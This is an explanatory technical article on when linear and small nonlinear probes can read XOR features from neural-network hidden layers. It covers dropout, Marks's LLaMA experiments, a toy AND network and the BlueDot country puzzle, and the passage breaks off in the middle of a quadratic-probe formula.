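# How dropout and other training choices affect whether small probes can read XOR features from hidden layers

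## XOR features, probes and dropout: the basic ideas

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for one input are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to test whether they predict some property of the input. Researchers leave the network unchanged while training the probe.

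The XOR ("exclusive or") of two yes/no properties is true when exactly one of them is true. It is the simplest property that a linear probe, the most common kind, can miss even when the activations fully determine it. Whether the probe misses it depends on how the layer represents the XOR, which depends partly on how developers trained the network. One training choice is dropout, which randomly sets parts of the network to zero during training.

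An XOR feature combines two basic features and is true when exactly one of them is true. For example, the basic features could be that a short text mentions a food and that it mentions a country. "The soup is cheap" mentions only a food and "Norway is cold" mentions only a country, so the XOR feature is true of these two sentences. It is false of "Norway exports fish", which mentions a food and a country, and of "The train was late", which mentions neither.

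A real example comes from BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a prize contest from an organisation that runs AI safety courses. It supplied a model that answers eight yes/no questions about a short text. After one layer, a single direction in the activations describes each of seven features, and contestants had to find the eighth and explain its form. One solver's account, *one axis and two features*, says that a ready-made encoder turns the text into 384 numbers, which a five-layer network processes to give answers that are more than 95% accurate on all eight features. The eighth feature was country. Another solver's account, *solving the bluedot puzzle tais the velocity ring*, reports that a linear probe for country does no better than chance at that layer, because the layer stores country as an XOR with food. Yet the later layers get the country question right from those same activations,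 so the activations must contain the information.

Country is not an XOR in any ordinary sense, but it can be treated as the XOR of two other features. If c is the XOR of a and b, then a is also the XOR of b and c, so when a layer represents b and c plainly, a is the hard one to read. Networks can also make more XORs readable than they need to. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that linear readouts for XORs of input features are common in models.

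### Hidden layers and probes

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that layers before the last are called "hidden" because the training data specify only what the last layer should produce. What the hidden layers produce is determined during training. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can.

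A linear probe computes w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + c from activations h₁, …, hₙ and outputs "yes" when the total exceeds zero. A small nonlinear probe adds either one narrow hidden layer or squares and products of the activations along a few directions. Products are enough for an XOR, since a + b − 2ab equals the XOR of a and b when both are 0 or 1.

The practice of fitting a linear probe to every layer comes largely from Alain and Bengio (2016), *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and they blocked the probes' training signal from reaching the network so that the probes would not affect what it learned. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, with almost no increases along the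 way.

That result seems at first to conflict with information theory, because a layer computes its activations from the previous layer's and so cannot contain information about the input that the previous layer lacked. Alain and Bengio explained it using the example of a lion photograph. The raw bytes of the full image hold more information than a small picture of the same lion, but only the picture is useful to a person who needs to run. Their probes measured how easily a layer's information can be used. They considered probes with several layers but decided against them, partly because fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, with no inferior local solutions, and fitting a deeper one is not.

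### Why no line separates an XOR

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and suppose a layer holds nothing but the two basic features, a and b. A linear probe then answers "yes" when w₁a + w₂b + c > 0. To get the XOR right on all four combinations it has to satisfy four inequalities:

- neither property: c ≤ 0
- only a: w₁ + c > 0
- only b: w₂ + c > 0
- both properties: w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0

Adding the inequalities for "only a" and "only b" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Adding those for "neither" and "both" gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both, so no straight line separates XOR's true cases from its false ones. Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026) give a version of this proof in *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* and credit the observation to Minsky and Papert. The textbook chapter explains the same point using slopes. The answer must rise with b when a is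 false and fall with b when a is true, but a linear rule has only one weight for b.

A linear probe can still get three of the four combinations right. The rule "a or b" is linear (a + b − 0.5 > 0) and differs from XOR only when both properties hold. On data with equal numbers of all four combinations, it scores 75%, which is the maximum because no linear rule gets all four right. A linear probe's 74% accuracy on a balanced XOR is therefore no evidence that the layer holds anything beyond the two basic features, even though chance accuracy is 50%.

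The ceiling rises when the data are unbalanced. With a and b as coordinates, the four combinations are the corners of a square, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other three. Changing the XOR's answer for any single combination leaves one corner with a different answer from the rest. A linear rule can therefore get every combination right except the rarest, so its best score is 100% minus the rarest combination's share of the data. If food and country each appear in 10% of texts, independently of each other, only 1% of texts mention both, and the "or" rule scores 99% on the XOR.

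A fitted probe can also score lower than the best possible linear rule. On perfectly balanced data, the linear function with the smallest squared error gives 0.5 for every input, as the textbook chapter shows, so it favours neither answer. Removing a tenth of the examples in which both properties hold changes the fitted values to about 0.49 for neither property, 0.51 for either one alone and 0.54 for both. With a cut-off at 0.5, this is the "or" rule, which scores 75% on balanced test data. Very similar conditions can therefore produce a probe result near chance, like the one for country in BlueDot's puzzle, or one near 75%.

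### Two hidden units are enough

One hidden layer with two ReLU units removes the obstacle, and it can do so in more than one way. The textbook chapter's worked example counts the true properties and then corrects for the case where both are true:

XOR = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

The other solution takes the difference between the two properties and ignores its sign:

XOR = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

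This is |a − b|. In *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023) treat it as the simplest solution a person would write down. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) derives the same formula from the symmetry of the problem and notes that two ReLU units are the minimum.

| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Counting output | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | Difference output |
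|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, a linear probe on the two hidden units reads the XOR perfectly, because the output layer is itself such a probe. The counting layer gives the same activations for "only a" and "only b", so no later layer or probe can distinguish them. The difference layer distinguishes those two but gives the same activations for "neither" and "both". A probe for "both properties hold" can therefore be perfect on the counting layer, but no probe of any size can be perfect on the difference layer, even though the two networks give identical answers on all four inputs.

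Training can produce both solutions. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights. The 296 networks that reached a loss close to zero fell into six types. Apart from scale and an added constant, 34 networks had the counting solution and 83 had the difference solution. The largest group, with 88 networks, had a variant of the counting solution whose output peaks when the count is exactly one. Three of the six types depend only on the sum a + b, and the other three only on the difference. The pattern of similarity between activations for different inputs was nearly uncorrelated between these two families. With the task, architecture and optimiser fixed, the random starting weights alone can determine which code a layer ends up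 with. To show that dropout affects the code, a study therefore has to find a change that this variation doesn't explain.

### Dropout and weight decay

Regularisation is anything that developers add to training to restrain the solution, usually so that the network does better on new data. Dropout is one kind. For every training example it sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability p and scales up the units that remain:

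h̃ⱼ = mⱼhⱼ / (1 − p), where mⱼ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

The division keeps a unit's average activation the same. With p = 0.5, a unit whose activation is 3 becomes 0 half the time and 6 the other half, which still averages 3. After training, dropout is off and every unit is used. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) used p for the probability of keeping a unit and rescaled after training, by shrinking the weights. Both ways of rescaling match on average, but a reader who confuses the two meanings of p will mistake light dropout for heavy. Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop half of the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs.

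They wanted to prevent what they called co-adaptation, in which units work only when particular other units are present. Because dropout can remove any of the other units, each unit has to be useful alongside a random selection of them. Both two-unit XOR solutions above are co-adapted in this sense, because setting either unit to zero makes the output wrong on at least one of the four inputs.

Weight decay restrains the weights, whereas dropout disturbs the activations. Weight decay adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss L, the quantity that training reduces, so that training minimises L + λ·Σw², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under ordinary gradient descent, the penalty shrinks each weight by a small fixed fraction at every step, in addition to the change made to reduce L. Developers often combine the two methods, and Srivastava and colleagues found weight decay useful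 for networks with dropout.

A probe is also a trained model that researchers can regularise, so "dropout 0.1" in a paper may describe the network or the probe. Only regularising the network changes the activations that the probe reads. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained small networks to recover two coordinates from a scrambled version of them. A linear readout recovered the coordinates perfectly with or without weight decay, even though the coordinates accounted for 99% of the variation in the activations with strong weight decay and 78% without it.

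Regularising the probe changes which patterns it picks up in the activations, but not the activations themselves. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a two-layer probe with dropout of 0.1 and a little weight decay on the activations of several language models, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a smaller one, also with dropout of 0.1. These settings describe only the probes, not how developers trained the models, but they can still affect whether a probe reads an XOR. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation*, reading an XOR takes larger weights than reading a basic feature, so a penalty on the probe's weights is greater for the XOR.

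### Present, readable, used

The claim that a layer "represents" an XOR can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the layer contains the information, meaning that its activations determine, or at least help to predict, whether the XOR is true. This claim is false only when the layer gives inputs with different answers activations that are the same or overlap too much to tell apart, as the difference layer does for "both properties hold". Any layer that holds the two basic features separately contains the XOR in this sense, even if no part of the network combines them.

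A stronger claim is that a given probe can read the XOR on new data, and do so better than a stated baseline. The claim has to specify the probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present and whether it can be decoded linearly, and cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes did. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent. If a nonlinear probe succeeds, it may have computed the XOR itself, since two ReLU units are enough to compute an XOR from its basic features.

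A linear probe that beats the 75% ceiling on balanced data is more informative, because some nonlinear step before the probe must have partly combined the features. The network need not have learned that step. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained digit classifier cut a linear probe's test error from 8% to 2%, and Kutluozen and colleagues show that a wide enough random layer can make almost any smooth property linearly readable.

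A probe's score can't establish whether the network uses the XOR. Testing that requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. *Refit the Probe* describes a common version. The experimenter scales the probe's direction to a unit vector ŵ, replaces the activations h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ to remove their component along ŵ, and measures how much the network's accuracy drops. A large drop suggests that the network relied on something along that direction. A small drop is harder to interpret because the same information may remain in other directions. The paper's subtitle includes the warning that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test".

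## How XORs that a network was never trained to compute become linearly readable

A linear probe's 75% accuracy limit on XOR applies only when a layer holds just the two basic features. Any unit that responds to the two features in combination can let the probe exceed that limit, whatever the unit is for. Networks have many such units, so an XOR that serves no purpose can become readable as a side effect. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in language models, and why.

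### The interaction between two features

Average a layer's activations over all inputs with the same values of a and b, and call the result h(a, b). The four averages define an interaction:

Δ = h(1,1) − h(1,0) − h(0,1) + h(0,0)

This is the change that a makes to the activations when b is true, minus the change it makes when b is false. Write u for h(1,0) − h(0,0), the effect of a alone, and v for h(0,1) − h(0,0), the effect of b alone. Then

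h(a, b) = h(0,0) + a·u + b·v + ab·Δ

If Δ is zero, the four points form a parallelogram, and no linear probe can get the XOR right on all of them. If Δ points outside the plane of u and v, the four points span three dimensions, like the corners of a pyramid with a triangular base. The products of the probe's weights w with u, v and Δ can then take any three values, and the probe's constant can set the score of h(0,0) to zero. That makes all 16 yes/no functions of a and b linearly readable, including these four:

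| Function | w·u | w·v | w·Δ | Score for neither | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a or b | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR can be linearly readable without any unit computing it. One unit for a, one for b and one for "both a and b" are enough, since they give Δ = (0, 0, 1).

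An interaction outside the plane is sufficient to make the XOR linearly readable, but not necessary. The two-unit difference layer has u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and Δ = (−1, −1), so its four points lie in a plane, yet a linear probe can read the XOR. It can't read "both properties hold". Some such loss is unavoidable, because when four points lie in a plane, there is always at least one yes/no function that a linear probe can't read, along with its opposite.

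Individual inputs scatter around the averages, so the length of Δ matters as well as its direction. Suppose u, v and Δ are at right angles, u and v have length 1, and Δ has length 0.1. The weight vector for reading a then has length 1. The weight vector for reading the XOR has length √(1 + 1 + 400), or about 20, so it magnifies the scatter about 20 times as much. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.02 in every direction, a probe for a makes practically no errors, while a probe for the XOR is wrong about 11% of the time.

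We can also measure the interaction without a probe. On balanced data, the average activation when the XOR is true minus the average when it is false equals −Δ/2. The XOR therefore contributes |Δ|²/16 to the total variance of the activations.

Neuroscientists have long studied a version of this idea called mixed selectivity, in which a neuron's response depends on several variables at once. Unlike neurons that only add two variables, neurons that combine them nonlinearly contribute to Δ, and a population of such neurons lets a simple readout draw many more distinctions. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) is a well-known statement of this argument. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) cites it in connection with artificial neurons that respond to unrelated inputs.

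### The dispute over truth probes

Interest in useless XORs in language models grew out of an argument about detecting what a model knows. Burns and colleagues had proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a linear probe for truth without being given any correct answers. It turns each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe assigns them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

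(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term favours probabilities that add up to one, as those of a statement and its negation should, and the second favours confident answers. Before training, the method subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, does the same for the "No" texts, and rescales both groups. This should stop the probe from reading the last word.

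Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss does not distinguish truth from other yes/no properties of the questions. For any such property, both terms of the loss are zero if the probe's output on the text ending in "Yes" (p⁺) is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, and its output on the text ending in "No" (p⁻) is the opposite. This probe computes the XOR of the property and whether the text ends in "No".

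The proof shows that such probes exist, but a linear probe might still be unable to express them. To find out what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The two possible answers were "positive" and "negative". The probes' accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%, and a substantial number of the runs separated banana from shed perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt, each "positive" or "negative", were the same, which is also an XOR with yes and no swapped.

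For a linear probe to learn the banana distinction in this way, the activations must linearly represent the XOR of the added word and the answer word. Marks doubted that they did. Shah, a coauthor of the paper, replied that language models may often represent XORs like this, though not necessarily for every pair of features. Marks then ran experiments, expecting to prove Shah wrong.

### Marks's experiments

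Marks reported the results in January 2024. Marks tested the language model LLaMA-2-13B on 1,500 statements, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and their negations. Half of the statements had "Alice:" in front and the rest had "Bob:", and each negation had the same name as its statement. This gave three basic features: whether the text starts with Alice, whether it contains "not", and whether the statement is true.

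The probes read the 5,120 activations at layer 14 for the full stop that ends each text. Marks trained them on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest. A linear probe with 5,120 inputs can fit almost any labelling of the 2,400 training texts, so only the test scores are evidence that an XOR is linearly readable. The XOR probes scored perfectly or almost perfectly on the test texts.

Some of these XORs are less surprising than others. The XOR of "contains 'not'" and "is true" holds exactly when the city is in the named country. Computing this first would help a model judge the statements, so it may be a basic feature for the model. The XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains 'not'" has no such meaning, but its probe also succeeded. Marks also tried putting the names at the end, and using generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". The XOR probes' accuracy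 was still at or near 100%.

Marks also tested probes after a step similar to the centring in contrast-consistent search. The average activation of statements containing "not" was subtracted from each of their activations, and statements without "not" were centred on their own average in the same way, so that a linear probe could no longer read "not". Probes for XORs involving "not" still had good accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a high score on the original activations, because centring also removes the "or" shortcut. Let a be "starts with Alice" and b be "contains 'not'". After centring, the average points are ±u/2 without "not" and ±(u + Δ)/2 with it. If Δ were zero, the two pairs of points would coincide, and a probe for the XOR would score 50% instead of the 75% possible with the shortcut.

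The interaction was still weak compared with the basic features. Marks ranked the directions in the activations by how much the data varied along them. "Not" lay along the first direction and Alice along the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onward. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's, which would be hard to explain if the XORs were as strong as the basic features.

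Other attempts found XORs to be less readable. One researcher used an internal model and 100,000 Amazon reviews with "Alice" or "Bob" added at the start. Probes for the name and the review's sentiment each scored above 90%, but the XOR probe's accuracy varied by layer and reached at most 75%. The researcher called the result preliminary. It rules out a near-perfectly readable XOR, though a weakly readable one remains possible. If a probe reads the name perfectly and the sentiment with 90% accuracy, the "or" rule scores only 70% on the XOR, while a perfect combination of the two readings would score 90%.

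Another test used Pythia-70m, a small language model with saved copies from throughout training. The XOR probe exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. These tests show that not every language model allows near-perfect XOR probes. But they differ from Marks's in model size, variety of texts and how plainly the features show in the wording, so we can't tell which difference matters.

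### Chance, width and duplicated features

Perhaps XORs become readable by chance, because a large network applies so many nonlinear functions to its inputs. Similarly, Hänni and colleagues proved that a single ReLU layer with random weights makes the "and" of every pair of inputs linearly readable when only a few inputs are true at once.

The proof constructs the readout for a pair of features a and b by splitting the units into those whose weights for a and b have the same sign and those whose weights have opposite signs. If at most one of the features is true, the two groups have the same average output. If both are true, same-sign weights reinforce each other and opposite-sign weights partly cancel. ReLU removes the negative totals but keeps the large positive ones, so the same-sign group has a higher average. Subtracting the opposite-sign group's average from the same-sign group's therefore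 gives a signal for "a and b", which is enough to make the XOR readable too.

The readout error comes from the other active inputs and shrinks as the layer gets wider. The layer needs on the order of 1/ε² units, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep every readout within ε of the right answer, so halving the error takes about four times as many units. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain the XORs Marks found.

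Marks had already tested a version of the chance explanation by shuffling the weights within each of LLaMA's weight matrices, which keeps their values but destroys the structure learned in training. Probes could still read Alice and "not", since the same word always produces the same input, but their accuracy on the XOR of the two no longer exceeded 75%.

The theorem and the control are compatible, because the theorem guarantees a small error only when the layer is wide enough and the inputs are sparse enough. Whether an XOR is readable also depends on how strongly its features affect each unit. If a feature shifts a unit's input by a small fraction r of the input's usual spread, its effect on the unit's average output is proportional to r, but the interaction between two such features is proportional to r². At r = 0.1, the interaction is about ten times weaker than the individual effects.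 In the shuffled model, the name and "not" were only two of many words influencing the activation at the full stop, so their interaction may have been too weak for a probe to read. The control is therefore evidence against random processing as the source of the near-perfect probes in LLaMA, but it doesn't show that random layers can't make XORs readable.

Fabien Roger passed lists of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU blocks with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. He treated single positions in the list as the basic features. Their XORs were linearly readable when the list consisted of many copies of a shorter list, but not when every position was a separate feature.

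The copies matter because they reduce the number of distinct features that share the layer. A random unit that reads 64 copies of a feature adds up 64 random weights, which has the same effect as one larger random weight on a single copy. In a layer with 512 units and 512 distinct inputs, the inputs form 130,816 pairs, far more than the units can represent separately when about half of the features are true at any time. If the inputs are instead 64 copies each of eight features, there are only 28 pairs. Sparse inputs also reduce interference, because few pairs are active at once.

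Roger's comparison therefore changes both the number of copies of each feature and the number of distinct features that share the units. Roger noted that features in language models are often highly redundant, though perhaps not enough to produce this effect. The distinction also matters for dropout, which may encourage a network to duplicate its features without reducing the number of distinct ones.

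### By-products of learned features

Training could also produce the interaction indirectly, through features the network uses. If a is "the first name is Michael" and b is "the last name is Jordan", representing "a and b" is obviously useful to a language model, and once it does, a probe can read the XOR as well. Alice and "not" have no such joint meaning, but many other learned features might each be slightly more or less common when both are present than their separate effects would predict, and a probe could add these small signals together. Marks gave this explanation the most weight, and it fits the shuffled control, since shuffling destroys learned features.

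The difficulty is that the probe may need thousands of features. Suppose each feature is a yes/no property that is true about half the time, and that Alice and "not" together raise its probability by five percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects. If the features are otherwise independent and the probe can read Alice and "not" without error, it needs about 9,000 features to read the XOR with 99% accuracy. LLaMA's layer has only 5,120 dimensions. With an excess of 20 percentage points, about 540 features would be enough. Marks thought it would be surprising if so many features, or a few very clean ones, tracked an arbitrary pair in this way.

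The two basic features can interfere with each other without any related features. Language models copy information between words through attention heads, each of which divides a fixed amount of attention among the words so far. If one head copies both "Alice" and "not", each gets less attention when the other is present. The layer then represents Alice slightly differently depending on whether the text contains "not", and that difference is the interaction Δ.

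One such head is not enough to make the XOR linearly readable. Suppose that either word takes half of the head's attention when it appears alone, and that each takes a third when both appear. The point for "both" then lies two-thirds of the way from h(0,0) to where simple addition would put it. For the XOR to be readable, it would have to lie less than halfway, before the line that joins "only a" and "only b". Competition for attention within one head always leaves it beyond the halfway point. Two heads with different amounts of competition can make the XOR readable, because their combined interaction no longer lies in the plane of u and v. A later ReLU layer can also do this. Interference is therefore more effective when the network carries the same feature along several routes, which is another form of redundancy.

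Marks found a small interaction, which both interference and the sum of many weak signals should produce. Telling these explanations apart would require tracing which heads and units produce Δ, and Marks's probes can't do that.

### A network trained on every pairwise AND

A toy model shows in detail how a network's useful computation makes unneeded XORs readable. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained a network to output the AND of every pair of 100 yes/no inputs, exactly three of which were true at a time. The network had 4,950 outputs but usually only 1,000 hidden ReLU units, followed by a linear readout. Training included some weight decay.

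The network did not assign separate units to separate pairs. Every unit read every input, with one of two weights that were typically about 0.1 and −0.25. Roughly three-quarters of the weights had the positive value, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs a and b, the units therefore fall into four classes. With a constant of 0.05 in each unit, and ignoring the other 98 inputs, their outputs are:

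| Class | Weight for a | Weight for b | Share of units | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units in class A simply add the two inputs, so they contribute nothing to the interaction. In the other classes, ReLU cuts off negative totals and creates one: −0.1 for B1 and B2, and 0.05 for C. The four patterns of output are linearly independent, so a suitable weighted sum can reproduce any function of a and b:

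| Function | Weight on A | Weight on B1 | Weight on B2 | Weight on C | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 64 |
| b | 4 | −4 | 8/3 | −8/3 | about 46 |
| XOR | 0 | 20/3 | 20/3 | −40/3 | about 267 |

The XOR readout sums to 0.15 × 20/3 = 1 when only one input is true. It sums to 0 when neither is true, because the three terms cancel, and when both are true, because all the units involved output zero. The paper gives the second row as the readout for the first input, a, but with these outputs that row returns the second input. Swapping its weights on B1 and B2 gives the readout for a, with the same sum of squares.

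The network was trained only to compute the "and", but the XOR can be read linearly from the same hidden units. The sum of squared weights is almost six times as large for the XOR as for a basic feature. The ratio is larger still when counted over individual units, because the XOR depends most on class C, which has the fewest units to share the weight. If each class divides its total evenly among its units, the sum of squares over all the units is about 12.5 times as large for the XOR as for b. Independent noise in the units affects the XOR more by the same factor. This is one reason why a regularised probe trained to read a basic feature may make little use of the XOR direction.

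The XOR of two unrelated features may be readable because the network processes both features with the same units. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, another account of the same experiments, argues that each output benefits from using all the units, because averaging over more of them reduces the noise from other inputs. A network that has to compute "and" for pairs within two separate groups of inputs may therefore use one shared set of units for both groups. A probe can then combine an input from one group with an input from the other, even though no output required that combination.

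The model also supports part of the chance explanation. When Newgas froze the hidden layer at random weights and trained only the readout, the loss was worse by only a constant factor. The layer needs a varied mixture of its inputs, which random weights already provide and training improves.

However, the effect depends on sparse inputs. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were true at once, training began to favour other solutions, especially in narrow layers. One of them approximated "a and b" by 0.4·(a + b), which has no interaction between a and b and so doesn't make their XOR linearly readable. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether most features in real language models are sparse enough. Newgas also had only indirect evidence that language models contain circuits like this one. For now, the best-supported explanation of Marks's results is that the XORs are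 a by-product of useful computation. This is consistent with the shuffled control, and the toy model is an example of a trained network in which it happens.

### Why a layer cannot make every XOR readable

Shah suggested that networks might also compute XORs because they are useful. If a, b and their XOR are all linearly readable, so is every other function of a and b, and later layers can use any of them. Early layers might even compute many combinations before it is clear which ones the task requires. An XOR with "not" is plausibly useful, since negation reverses the truth of a statement. It is much harder to see a use for the XOR of "true" and "banana", so this explanation covers it only if the network has learned to compute XORs in bulk.

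Making every possible XOR linearly readable would quickly become impossible as the number of features grows. There are 2ⁿ XORs of n features, counting those of three or more features, which are true when an odd number of the features are true. These XORs can be written as a table with a row for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and a column for each XOR, containing +1 where the XOR is false and −1 where it is true. If linear probes can read every column from D activations, then each entry in the table has the same sign as a weighted sum of D + 1 numbers, namely the activations and a constant.

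The smallest number of terms for which this can work is called the table's sign-rank. A theorem that Forster published in 2002 implies that the sign-rank is at least the number of rows divided by the table's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For this table the norm is 2^(n/2), so the bound is

2ⁿ / 2^(n/2) = 2^(n/2)

If all combinations of n features can occur and each probe must be right on all of them, making every XOR of those features linearly readable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions, counting the probe's constant term as one dimension. The bound is 4,096 for 24 features and about 5,793 for 25. A layer with 5,120 activations, like the one Marks probed, therefore cannot make every XOR of 25 independent features linearly readable, however the network computes them.

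XORs of pairs need far fewer dimensions. One for each feature and one for each product of two features are enough, so 100 features can be handled with 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 dimensions. LLaMA's layer could in principle hold all of these, though it would have little room for anything else. Marks's results could therefore hold for a great many pairs, but not for combinations of arbitrary size. Chance and interference would produce such a limit without any mechanism to enforce it, because the interaction among three weak features is even weaker than between two.

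## XOR codes that a linear probe misses and a small nonlinear probe finds

An interaction between two features can make an XOR readable even though the network doesn't use it. It can also prevent every linear probe from reading a feature that the network does use. The network in BlueDot's puzzle represents country in this way. Several contestants published analyses that seem to disagree about what the code is, but their findings are compatible.

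### Seven features that both probes read and one that divides them

The puzzle uses MiniLM as a frozen, pretrained encoder, followed by a five-layer network with a ReLU after each of the first four layers. The layer studied in the puzzle has 64 units. The eight features are number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part.

BlueDot calls this layer only "layer L", while solvers call it hidden 2, h2, the output of the third ReLU, or the ReLU on the second layer. Counting the four ReLU layers from zero gives h0 to h3, so h2 and the third ReLU are the same layer. "The second layer" almost certainly also means h2, because country is linearly readable in the layers on either side of h2.

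For each feature, one solver trained a linear probe and a small nonlinear probe with one hidden layer, and scored both by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random text with the feature higher than a random text without it, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, one no better than chance 0.5, and a perfectly reversed one 0. AUC requires no threshold and doesn't depend on how common the feature is.

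| Feature | Linear probe, AUC | Small nonlinear probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Question | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Colour | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Food | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Sentiment | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| **Country** | **0.487** | **0.987** |
| Person | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Body part | 0.999 | 0.998 |

AUC suits this problem because the "or" shortcut does not raise it, although the shortcut can bring a linear probe's accuracy on a balanced XOR to 75%. Suppose a layer holds only two basic features and all four combinations are equally common. Leaving out the constant, a linear probe gives the XOR's true cases the scores w₁ and w₂, and its false cases 0 and w₁ + w₂. Both pairs are symmetric about (w₁ + w₂)/2, so the AUC is exactly 0.5 for any weights.

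Accuracy is less stable because a linear probe tends to give the same answer to most texts with the same combination of features, so small chance variations in the training data can move its accuracy well away from 50% in either direction. Two other solvers found that linear probes for country were right 43% and 44.5% of the time, against about 96% for nonlinear probes. The scores below 50% are not a sign of a reversed signal here.

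### Country is not a function of two other labels

A nonlinear probe may succeed only because it combines simpler features itself, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) also warns. If the texts that mention a country were exactly those that mention either a colour or a person but not both, country would be the XOR of the other two labels. A nonlinear probe could then compute it from the layer's codes for colour and person, even if the layer had no code for country.

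The solver who measured the AUCs tested for this using only the labels. The seven other features form 21 pairs, and for each pair the solver counted how often country matched their XOR, their AND and their OR. The 63 match rates ranged from 48.6% to 51.2%. In a sample of 1,500 texts, the number this solver used to compare country with food, chance alone typically shifts such a rate by 1.3 points.

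These 63 checks show that country is not a yes/no function of any two other labels, even a function the solver didn't try, such as "food but not person". If each label is written as +1 for true and −1 for false, every such function is a weighted sum of a constant, the two labels and their product. The XOR check shows that country is uncorrelated with the product. The "and" and "or" checks together show that country's correlations with the two labels add up to zero. Since this holds for every pair among seven labels, each correlation must be close to zero. The checks don't cover functions of three or more labels.

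Food and country are also independent of each other. The sample had 368 texts with neither, 386 with only food, 381 with only country and 365 with both.

### From a quadratic probe to a single axis

The solver next plotted the activations, and texts about countries seemed to lie closer to the centre than other texts. The solver then computed the average activation of each class and assigned every text to the class whose average was nearer. This gave 49.5% accuracy, and the solver concluded that the country texts have no single centre.

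That conclusion doesn't follow. The points equally far from two centres form a flat boundary, so the nearest-centre rule is itself a linear probe. It would fail even if all the country texts formed one tight cluster and the others surrounded it evenly, because the two averages would be the same. A better test would measure the distance to the country texts' centre alone and compare it with a threshold.

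The whole activation vector tended to be shorter for country texts, and ranking texts by its length, shortest first, gave an AUC of 0.79. But this length combines all 64 directions, and those unrelated to country add noise.

A quadratic probe can find which directions matter. It computes

score = xᵀWx + w·x + b

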